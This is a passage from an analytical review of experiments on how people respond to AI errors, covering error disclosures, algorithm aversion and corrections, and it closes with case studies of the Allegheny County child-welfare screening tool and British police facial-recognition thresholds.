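Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested this kind of disclosure on 225 Mechanical Turk workers in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). They argue that developers often cannot fix a known flaw without causing new ones, so telling users about it can be a useful stopgap. Participants spotted fake hotel reviews, sorted satellite images into ten classes or identified ten species of bird. For each task, one group worked alone, a second saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers plus a short description of the AI's behavior whenever an item was of a type the AI handled badly.

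Each participant judged 30 items. The experimenters scripted the AI's answers to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items of one weak kind, and one of five of another. In the hotel review task, the weak kinds were reviews with fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, the AI confused two species of wren and two species of woodpecker.

In the hotel review and bird tasks, people who saw the descriptions did significantly better than people who worked alone. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 6 to 22 percentage points for the reviews and 0 to 16 for the birds. But they did not do significantly better overall than people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions, which is the comparison that isolates the effect of disclosure. The satellite task showed no significant overall differences. People working alone were already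 right about 90% of the time, and those with the AI caught its errors without descriptions.

Across the three tasks, the AI was weak on six kinds of cases, and the descriptions clearly helped on only one, the woodpeckers. People who saw just the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and the descriptions removed this disadvantage. This supports the assumption that people can set aside a wrong answer once they know to distrust it. But the woodpeckers were an easy case for disclosure. People could tell the two species apart by themselves, and they learned from the description that the model confused them, so anyone who doubted its answer knew which alternative to consider.

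Cabrera and colleagues think that participants judging the hotel reviews did not know whether to override the AI, even when they knew it was probably wrong. Their own judgement was not a good substitute, since people working alone got only 56% of the reviews right. They could have used the description to do better, because if a model is right 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who reversed the AI's answer on both kinds of review where it was weak, and followed it otherwise, would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right. The AI got 22, and the average participant with descriptions got fewer. A more useful disclosure might have told participants what to do, for example "choose the opposite of the model's answer on these reviews".

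Cabrera and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to people relying more on the AI for ordinary items, which they had not predicted. They suggest that an AI seems more dependable when its errors fall into known categories. The averages for hotel reviews are consistent with this. On ordinary reviews, people who saw only the AI's answers beat unaided participants by about 14 points, and people who also saw the descriptions beat them by about 21. But the paper reports no significant difference between the two AI groups on ordinary items in any task. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

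The experiment also does not show whether describing a failure pattern is more useful than giving an accurate error rate. The experimenters told everyone who had the AI that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the items they saw, because the experimenters wanted to include enough items the AI was weak on without making the task too long. Nobody learned the true rate, so the experiment could not measure how much the descriptions added to it.

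The descriptions did not significantly change how much participants trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or how willing they were to use it again. Measuring only trust would therefore have missed the effect on their decisions about woodpeckers.

Other evidence on disclosing failure patterns is scarce. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reviews 18 studies relevant to false answers from AI systems that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. It finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial, for example, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used diagnostic advice. The review describes information about where a system tends to fail as more promising, but only one of the 18 studies, by Cabrera and colleagues, gave users such information. The review overstates that study's results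 when it says the descriptions improved error detection across all three tasks, because they clearly helped with only one of the six kinds of case where the AI was weak.

None of the 18 studies compared how carefully people check answers on different subjects. An airline might tell customers that its chatbot is often wrong about refunds but reliable about baggage. There is no good evidence on whether those customers would then check the refund answers more.

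### Showing people examples of errors

A developer could also let users examine some of the model's errors instead of describing a pattern. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people, who also had to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants judged ten reviews alone and then again with the AI's advice, which was right on eight. Most of them then "debugged" the AI on eight more reviews. For each one, they saw the AI's verdict with the most influential words highlighted, corrected the highlighting, decided whether the verdict was right, and then received feedback. A control group judged the same eight reviews without debugging or feedback, and everyone then judged a final ten.

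The researchers expected debugging to improve people's estimates of the AI's accuracy and help them rely on it at the right times. They also expected the order of the examples to matter. The results supported none of these hypotheses. Among people who did the exercise, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. They switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%. When they started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched 30% of the time, down from 38%. When they started out right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 61% of the time, down from 64%.

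He and colleagues warn that seeing an AI's weaknesses early may lead people to under-rely on it. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the before-and-after figures, because the changes did not differ significantly between the groups, including the control group. Participants also took 51 minutes on average, rather than the 30 the researchers had expected, so tiredness could explain part of the decline.

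The choice of examples may have contributed too. Half of the eight example verdicts were wrong, compared with 20% of the verdicts on the reviews that counted. Anyone who took the examples as representative would have concluded that the AI was much worse than it was, though participants' average estimate hardly moved, from 6.0 correct verdicts out of ten to 5.9. They had underrated the AI from the start, so an exercise that stressed its errors was unlikely to correct their main mistake.

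He and colleagues chose examples that varied in how informative the highlighted words were, and nothing suggests that the errors had a common feature. Participants may have had no failure pattern to find. Someone who uses a model every day might notice a pattern without being told, but people who see eight mixed examples are more likely to learn that the model makes mistakes than to learn when it makes them.

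### When errors on one task affect another

The invented example assumed that people would keep using the model as before on ordinary cases after the disclosure. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a similar assumption with 611 people, who predicted how much water two fictional crops would need. One crop was easy to predict because participants received a rule of thumb for it, and the other was hard. For each crop, participants could use their own prediction or delegate the task to an AI.

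Before deciding, participants saw 20 rounds of the AI's predictions for both crops and completed 10 practice rounds with feedback. For some participants, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. For others, it was just as good on the easy crop but made large systematic errors on the hard one. Those errors shouldn't have affected decisions about the easy crop, since participants could see the AI's record on that crop directly.

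People delegated fewer of the easy predictions to the AI when it was bad at the hard crop. The share fell from 46% to 35% in the version of the experiment where random variation put most predictions slightly off, and from 52% to 41% in the version where the variation was rare but large. This reduced people's earnings, because their own predictions for the easy crop were off by about eight or nine units on average and the AI's by about three, and each unit cost them one coin out of a possible 35.

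In the second version, participants delegated the easy crop less, even though their estimates of the AI's accuracy on it did not change significantly. They rated the AI as less reliable and less trustworthy overall, and this general impression seems to have changed their decisions. In the bail experiment, by contrast, warnings changed people's estimates but not their decisions.

The spillover did not always reduce reliance. Erlei and colleagues also tested an AI that was good at the hard crop but bad at the easy one. In the first version, its errors on the easy crop did not significantly change how often people delegated the hard one (73% against 78%). In the second, people delegated the hard crop more often when the AI was bad at the easy one (82% against 71%). The researchers had not expected this. Perhaps the AI's predictions for the hard crop looked impressive next to its poor record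 on the easy one.

In the 1,000-case example, an 11-point fall in reliance would reduce the benefit of disclosure but not cancel it. If people rejected the model's answer on every flawed case and on a random 11% of ordinary ones, they would lose about 15 of the 40 correct answers they had gained. Disclosure would do net harm only if they rejected the model's answer on more than about 30% of ordinary cases.

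It is unclear how often this kind of spillover would happen in practice. The two crops were similar tasks, and participants saw the AI's results for both side by side. Cabrera and colleagues saw hints of the opposite effect when a description appeared only on the items it concerned, perhaps because people found its absence elsewhere reassuring. Spillover may also be sensible when people have less information. A user with no record of a model's performance on one task can reasonably treat its errors on a related task as a warning.

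### Explanations that expose a biased model

Some developers show users why a model produced an output, hoping users will spot bad reasoning. The US Food and Drug Administration has called for medical AI whose logic clinicians can review, according to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the University of Michigan's health system. A clinician who sees that a model relied on something irrelevant has, in effect, received a disclosure about that output.

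*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this works. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two cases without AI, three with a standard AI model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

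About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which marked the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
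| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The best estimate is that the heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost by using a biased model, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the heatmaps might have prevented well over half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

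It is hard to recognise a bias from a heatmap. The clinician has to notice that the bright area is over bone, realise that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia, and infer that the model is using it as a sign of age. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, told Malcom and Smith that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. No group read a plain statement such as "this model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80", which clinicians could have applied immediately because they know their patients' ages. The experiment is good evidence against relying on heatmaps to reveal a bias, but it didn't test whether describing the bias would work.

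Jabbour and colleagues collected their data in 2022 and early 2023, and diagnostic models have changed since. But the experiment depended mainly on how clinicians reacted to a confident wrong answer, which a better model can also give. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The neurosurgeons' model was helpful overall, so an explanation had fewer errors to reveal than in the test with biased models.

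Newer experiments with chatbots suggest that cues about individual outputs help most when they make an answer easier to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when there were links to sources or when the incorrect explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check an answer against a source, but a fluent explanation may make the answer feel complete.

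The same review covers a 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues that came closer to telling people which parts of an output might be wrong. In it, 400 people worked on logic problems from the American law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried a disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was uncertain about, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after choosing badly.

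### Correcting an output after someone has used it

A hospital may discover that a model's scores were wrong only after its doctors have acted on them. Telling the doctors then may have less effect than telling them beforehand, because people often keep using false information after learning it is false. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, call this the continued influence effect and note that it can persist even when a correction is clear and credible.

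Psychologists have two main accounts of the effect. One is that people build a mental model of what happened, and a correction removes a piece of it without supplying a replacement. Suppose an AI diagnoses pneumonia, which explains why a patient is breathless, and the hospital then withdraws the diagnosis. The doctor no longer has an explanation for the breathlessness, so may return to pneumonia. The other account is that the claim and its correction both remain in memory, and the claim sometimes comes to mind without the correction. A doctor who would remember the withdrawal if asked might still think of pneumonia first.

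Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is a gap in the explanation, a correction should include the right answer or at least a plausible alternative. The correction should appear when the doctor makes the next decision, ideally beside the old output, if the problem is retrieval. An email with only the instruction "disregard last week's scores" provides neither an alternative answer nor a reminder at the time of the decision.

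Another possible remedy is to discredit the source. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, tested this with false reports about fictional events. According to Spearing and colleagues, people relied less on a source's false claims when told about its conflict of interest or poor track record, whether the source was a person or a media outlet. Disclosing a model's error rate is similar because it tells people the source's track record.

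Spearing and colleagues applied the idea to AI in two experiments with 1,223 people. In the first, 603 Americans read either an unrelated article or a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the view that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the one-sided article, and the researchers made some edits. Some readers saw a human author's name on it and others saw ChatGPT's. Everyone then rated their agreement with statements about the topic.

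The article made readers agree more with trickle-down economics, by about the same amount under either name. Some participants first read a passage explaining that AI-generated text can reflect human biases and contain outright falsehoods. They trusted AI-generated information less, but the article influenced them about as much as everyone else. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, placed after the article, had no significant effect on trust or agreement. In the second experiment, a correction of the article's content reduced its influence, but only the correction and the passage together eliminated it.

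These results favour specific corrections over general ones, but they are weak evidence that readers ignored what they knew about AI. Readers can judge an argument about taxes on its merits, so it may be reasonable for the author's identity to make little difference. A risk score has no argument to assess, so a disclosure about its source should matter more. The experiments also measured opinions rather than decisions, and the article came from GPT-3.5, which was already outdated when the paper appeared.

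Labelling content as AI-generated can also make people doubt accurate information. Spearing and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people rated headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI, whether or not the headlines were true.

People can also pick up a habit from a model rather than a false claim. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) introduced the tissue task that they later used to test general warnings. In their first experiment, with 169 psychology students, students who had the AI's help misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten samples it mislabelled, while those who worked alone misclassified 0.7.

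In later experiments, people who had worked with the AI kept making the same errors after its labels were removed. Nobody had told them that particular labels were wrong, so the experiments did not test correction, but they show that switching off a biased model may not remove the bias from the decisions of staff who used it. Some participants may have learned a false rule from the labels, for instance that a narrow majority of light cells counts as a positive. If so, telling them afterwards that the AI had made mistakes might not be enough, because they would now regard the rule as their own judgement. A correction would have to identify the kind of sample and state the right rule for it.

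The people who most need such a correction may also have the least reason to seek it. In the first experiment, students who repeated more of the AI's errors rated it as more accurate (a correlation of 0.56). High trust could have led them to copy its labels, but copying its labels could also have raised their trust. A student who accepted every wrong label would have seen no disagreement between the AI's answers and their own, and so no sign that anything needed correcting.

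## Staff who see the model fail for themselves

People who work with a model every day can learn about its errors without disclosure, because they see some of its outputs prove wrong. Their experience covers fewer cases than a published error rate, but it may affect their decisions more. In the best-known experiments on this question, people who watched a model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion.

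### The original experiments

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, reported five studies with 2,367 people in total. In Study 1, participants played a university admissions officer. They predicted how successful past business students had been, as a percentile of their class, from details such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. They also learned that analysts had built a statistical model to make the same predictions from the same details. The experimenters assigned them at random to four groups for a practice round of 15 students:

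- one group made forecasts and saw the right answers;
- one saw the model's forecasts and the right answers;
- one made forecasts and saw both the model's forecasts and the right answers;
- one skipped the practice round.

Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth and had to use the same forecaster for all ten.

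People who had seen the model's forecasts were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce their willingness to bet on themselves. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Seeing the model's forecasts also made people less likely to choose it when the alternative was another participant, and when the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers. On the airline task, people's average error was nearly twice the model's.

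Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's practice forecasts and a person's, usually their own. For 610 of them, the model's forecasts were more accurate than the person's. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it forecast, although this difference was not significant in the smaller of the two airline studies.

In the larger airline study, participants also estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right.

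| States ranked exactly right | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who had seen neither forecast | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Estimate by people who had seen both forecast | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual number | 6.0 | 2.2 |

Watching the model forecast made people's estimates more accurate, and they still expected it to get nearly twice as many states right as they would. But their decisions got worse. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 63% of those who had not seen it forecast bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. This drop matters, but most of those who had seen the forecasts still bet on the model.

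Part of the explanation may be that most people in Study 1 who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster chose the human. Average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen it forecast and 2.6 among those who had. Average confidence in their own forecasts was also about 2.6. Seeing the model's errors therefore removed its lead, so a modest loss of confidence could reverse many decisions, unlike in the bail experiment.

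Participants also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If they were right, it would make some sense to forgive a person's error more readily than a fixed model's. But in Study 2, where everyone practised with feedback, participants' average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles in the practice round to 28.6 in the paid round.

These studies do not show that seeing an error affects people more than being told about it. Dietvorst and colleagues never told participants the model's error rate, so they compared people who had seen its record with people who knew little about it and expected far too much of it. Telling people the accurate error rate might have lowered reliance just as much, as it did for the worst adviser in the lie-detection experiment.

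### What limits algorithm aversion

Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline study as a direct replication of the smaller one because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. They found the effect again with 1,036 people.

People's aversion to the model also depends on how well they think they can forecast alone. In Study 2, participants were less likely to choose the model when any forecast within 20 percentiles earned the full $1 than when their pay depended on their average error. The easier target raised their confidence in their own forecasts but did not significantly change their confidence in the model.

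The all-or-nothing choice probably made aversion look stronger than it would be at work, where people can usually follow a model on some cases and override it on others. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in further paid forecasting tasks that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

People also have to notice an error before it can put them off. Participants in the 2015 studies saw the right answer after every practice forecast, but many users get such feedback late or never. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes a 2008 laboratory study of a fault-diagnosis system. The system worked well at first and then gave faulty recommendations, which participants had to identify for themselves. All of them were complacent to some extent, gathering too little information to check the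 advice. Staff who rarely learn how their cases turned out may therefore be more prone to over-reliance than to aversion.

### The number, difficulty and timing of errors

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, varied how many errors people saw. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then saw a summary that included the error percentage, so they both saw the errors and were told the rate.

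For each new diagram, participants bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing that a successful diagram would earn them $0.50. Software drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. People do best under this rule by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

| Errors seen | Average bid | Expected reward if the error rate continued |
|---|---|---|
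| 1 in 10 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 in 10 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 in 10 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Seeing more errors reduced bids, but only by six cents from the lowest error rate to the highest, while the expected reward fell by 20 cents. The smaller drop in bids is partly justified, because ten diagrams are a small sample. But even someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely should have lowered their bid by about 17 cents. Participants may have relied mainly on their existing opinions of AI tools, or on how well they expected to write the instructions themselves. Every group saw at least one error, so the experiment does not measure how much a first error matters.

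Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more, because such failures are more surprising. The average bid was $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, not a significant difference (p = 0.161). They suggest that the two patterns were about equally easy to notice. This is plausible, since a user who can predict where a tool fails can avoid those tasks, whether or not a person would find them difficult.

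In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) held the number of errors constant and varied their timing and severity. They asked 364 people to act as military operators looking for security risks or as social media moderators protecting children. Each participant saw 14 images with an AI's classifications. In most groups, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point in between. The remaining groups saw no errors.

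Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, after a severe error on the last image, compared with 3.35 after a mild error in the same position. The differences between individual groups were significant only in the military version.

It is reasonable to trust a model less after a severe error, because severe errors do more harm. Letting the timing of an error affect trust is harder to justify, since one error in 14 is the same error rate wherever it falls. People who judge a model from experience may therefore be swayed by when its errors happened to occur, which a stated error rate would not show.

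The evidence for this is fairly weak, however. The main analysis included people who saw no errors, so the severity of an error could not have affected them. When Freel and colleagues excluded them, the effects of severity and timing were only just significant (p = 0.043 and p = 0.047), and the combined effect was not (p = 0.08). Participants also gave their ratings right after the last image, whereas at work they would go on to see more outputs. Some who saw an error on the first image said their opinion recovered as the AI got the rest right.

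Lower trust might not have changed what participants did, either. Freel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

### Wrong risk scores on a child-abuse hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how trained staff responded to wrong scores on real cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined decisions on the county's hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker decides whether to send each report for investigation ("screen in"). The worker knows what the caller said and can look up county records on the family, including earlier welfare cases and criminal history.

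In August 2016, the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. One of its two statistical models estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from the home, and the other estimates the chance of another call about the child. The worker sees a single score from 1 to 20, which is the highest across both models and all the children in the case. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool shows a "mandatory screen-in" flag. The worker can still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

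The fault occurred because some of the live database queries that supplied the models' inputs wrongly returned zeros. A model could therefore receive a count of zero earlier welfare cases for a family that had several. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. The tool did not show its inputs, so workers could not see the false zeros, but they could find the correct history in the county's records.

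The researchers compared the score each worker saw with the score the tool should have produced. If workers had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not the score was right. But among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, since the county then offered services to more than half of the families in the first group, compared with 15% in the second.

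The workers had not ignored the tool. Among cases that should have had a flag, they investigated 58% before the county introduced the tool and 71% afterward, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. The call workers showed little sign of algorithm aversion, although De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on such aversion concerns predictions of people's future behaviour, which this tool also makes.

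They had less success with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of the wrongly flagged ones, overriding the other 43% of wrong flags with a supervisor's approval each time. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) published a reanalysis under the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Their sample was somewhat different and included only 41 wrongly flagged cases. With so few cases, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so the difference from 66% could easily be due to chance.

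The reanalysis also found weak evidence that the wrong flags misled workers. Workers seemed more likely to investigate a wrongly flagged case than a similar case without a flag, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. Neither result met the researchers' strict standard for significance (p < 0.01). Workers may have followed wrong flags too often, even if they overrode them more often than correct ones.

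It could also be reasonable to correct low scores more readily than high ones, if missing an abused child is much worse than investigating a family unnecessarily. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which judges in Maryland showed the opposite pattern. The judges received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors, and they tended to discount those that were too harsh but follow those that were too lenient for violent offences.

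The fault did not affect cases at random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from other information about a case whether its score would be wrong, so they compared cases with the same correct score, adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the worker. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. The odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high. Families whose displayed score was too low seem to have been at greater risk than even the correct score indicated. The workers responded to that risk, but could have done so without realising that the score was wrong.

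### Why the hotline workers did better

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the county's records helped, since workers could find the information that the models lacked. Participants in the bail experiment had only a short description of each defendant. But good information is not enough, because participants in the tissue experiments could count the cells themselves and many still copied the AI's wrong labels.

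Experience may explain the difference. Many call workers had made these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a case from the records alone. Participants in the tissue experiments saw the AI's labels from the start of the task. If experience protected the call workers, staff who join after a tool is introduced may be more likely to follow its errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it.

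The workers could also depart from the score, and needed approval only to dismiss a flagged case. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If the hotline workers did the same, a wrong score of 12 would have had little influence on them, while a wrong flag would have been harder to dismiss.

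These conditions may not last. Adensamer and colleagues point out that organisations often expect staff to decide faster once they have such a tool. A worker with less time to read a family's records would be less able to make up for a wrong score.

Nobody had told the hotline workers about the fault, so the study does not show how staff respond to a disclosure. A worker who saw a low score for a family with a long history might have suspected an error, but the researchers knew only what workers decided, not why. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but recognise that workers might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the records.

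If the county had told staff that the tool sometimes missed a family's earlier welfare cases, they would have known what to check before accepting a low score.

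## Changing a threshold after a flaw is found: police facial recognition in Britain

The hotline workers in Allegheny County made up for wrong scores one family at a time. An organisation that learns of a flaw can instead change a setting that affects every later case. British police did this in 2024, after a test showed that their national face-search software returned more false matches for some groups than for others. They raised the similarity score required for a match, got far fewer matches, and lowered the requirement again within weeks.

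### How a face search works

Police use retrospective facial recognition after an event, when they have a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a CCTV camera or video doorbell. This picture is called the probe image. According to a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the software finds the face, converts its features into a numerical template and compares this with the templates of photographs on file. It gives each comparison a similarity score and lists the photographs with the highest scores.

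An operator can limit the length of the list and set a face-match threshold, a score below which the software drops a candidate. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two photographs show the same person, and the same score can mean something different in another company's software.

Two photographs of one person usually score higher than photographs of two different people, but the two ranges of scores overlap. A blurred picture of the right person may score lower than a sharp picture of a stranger who looks similar. Raising the threshold therefore removes some true matches as well as false ones.

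The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off for the 2020 Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. The laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 police custody photographs. The true-match rate is the share of searches that returned the right person when the collection also contained a photograph of the volunteer (3,513 searches). The false-match rate is the share that returned anybody when it did not (3,914 searches).

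| Threshold | True-match rate | False-match rate | Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

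The four columns on the right give false-match rates by the group of the person in the probe image. At a threshold of 0.80, the rates were 3.0% for Asian women and 5.3% for Asian men. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 removed nearly all false matches and lowered the true-match rate by 2.4 percentage points. Raising it further to 0.90 lowered the true-match rate by another 5.5 points, with almost no false matches left to remove.

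A single threshold produces different false-match rates if the software scores strangers in one group as more alike than strangers in another. That seems to have happened here, since most of the people the software wrongly returned belonged to the same group as the person in the probe image. The collection held about 30,000 photographs of each combination of sex and ethnicity, so the software did not have more Black women to choose from.

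Press reports focused on the finding that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. That ratio applies at a threshold of 0.80 and is very imprecise, because the 0.1% rate for white women represents about one false match in roughly 800 searches. The ratio is also a poor guide to choosing a threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would reduce the ratio to about five, but false matches per 1,000 searches would rise from 99 to 716 for Black women and from 1 to 149 for white women.

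Even at the strictest setting, 0.90, the true-match rate differed by group. The software found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the collection, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. Police also use face searches to identify missing and dead people, so a lower true-match rate can harm a group too.

### The rise and its reversal

Police have been able to search the Police National Database by face since 2013. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, supplies the system. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the NPL test reports that police now run around 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs.

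The first signs of bias appeared before the NPL test. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office tested the present algorithm in 2022. The Home Office found a seven-fold increase in correct matches over the previous algorithm, but the new one produced more false positives among women than men, and its performance varied across racial groups. The Home Office commissioned the NPL test in the winter of 2023.

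In September 2024, police chiefs learned from that work that the system was more likely to return wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the country's forces, then ordered a higher threshold. According to NPCC documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit", and the NPCC reversed its order the following month.

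HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects the police, later gave slightly different dates. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that the NPCC told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month. On either account, the higher threshold lasted only weeks.

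The public did not learn of the problem for another year, until the Home Office published the NPL report on 4 December 2025. The Home Office said the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances". The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had found out only the week before. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

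Neither the Home Office nor the NPCC would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office did say that at the setting in use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is on file. In the NPL test, the true-match rate reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or lower. The police are therefore probably using a setting at which false-match rates differ widely between groups.

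### What the lost matches were worth

Out of every 1,000 searches, 560 returned a potential match at the original threshold and 140 at the higher one. Raising the threshold therefore removed the potential matches from 420 of those searches, or about 10,500 searches a month at the current rate of use. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how many of the 420 had returned the right person, but the published figures don't show how many potential matches were correct.

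The table below applies the cost rule from the first section to three invented possibilities.

| True matches among the 420 | False matches avoided | Going back was right if a missed match is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 21 (5%) | 399 | 19 times as bad as a false one |
| 105 (25%) | 315 | 3 times as bad |
| 210 (50%) | 210 | equally bad |

The NPL results suggest that few of the lost matches were true. Even at 0.90, the software found 92% of the people who were in the collection. If the NPCC's higher setting was no stricter than 0.90 and worked as well on real police images, then 140 matches in 1,000 searches would mean that at most 152 of the people searched for were on file, because 92% of 152 is 140. Raising the threshold would then have removed at most 12 true matches and at least 408 false ones.

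However, real images, such as CCTV footage of a burglar, are often much worse than the laboratory's, which mostly show volunteers posing in good light and in focus. POST notes that facial recognition is worse at identifying people from low-quality pictures. If true matches from CCTV tend to score lower, a high threshold will remove many more than 12 of them.

Each extra photograph in a database also adds another chance of a false match. When the NPL tested a different system, made by the Japanese company NEC, a watchlist ten times as long produced ten times as many false matches, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on 'improved' facial recognition*. The Police National Database holds about 100 times as many photographs as the collection in the Cognitec test, so false matches at the original setting were probably much more common than in the laboratory.

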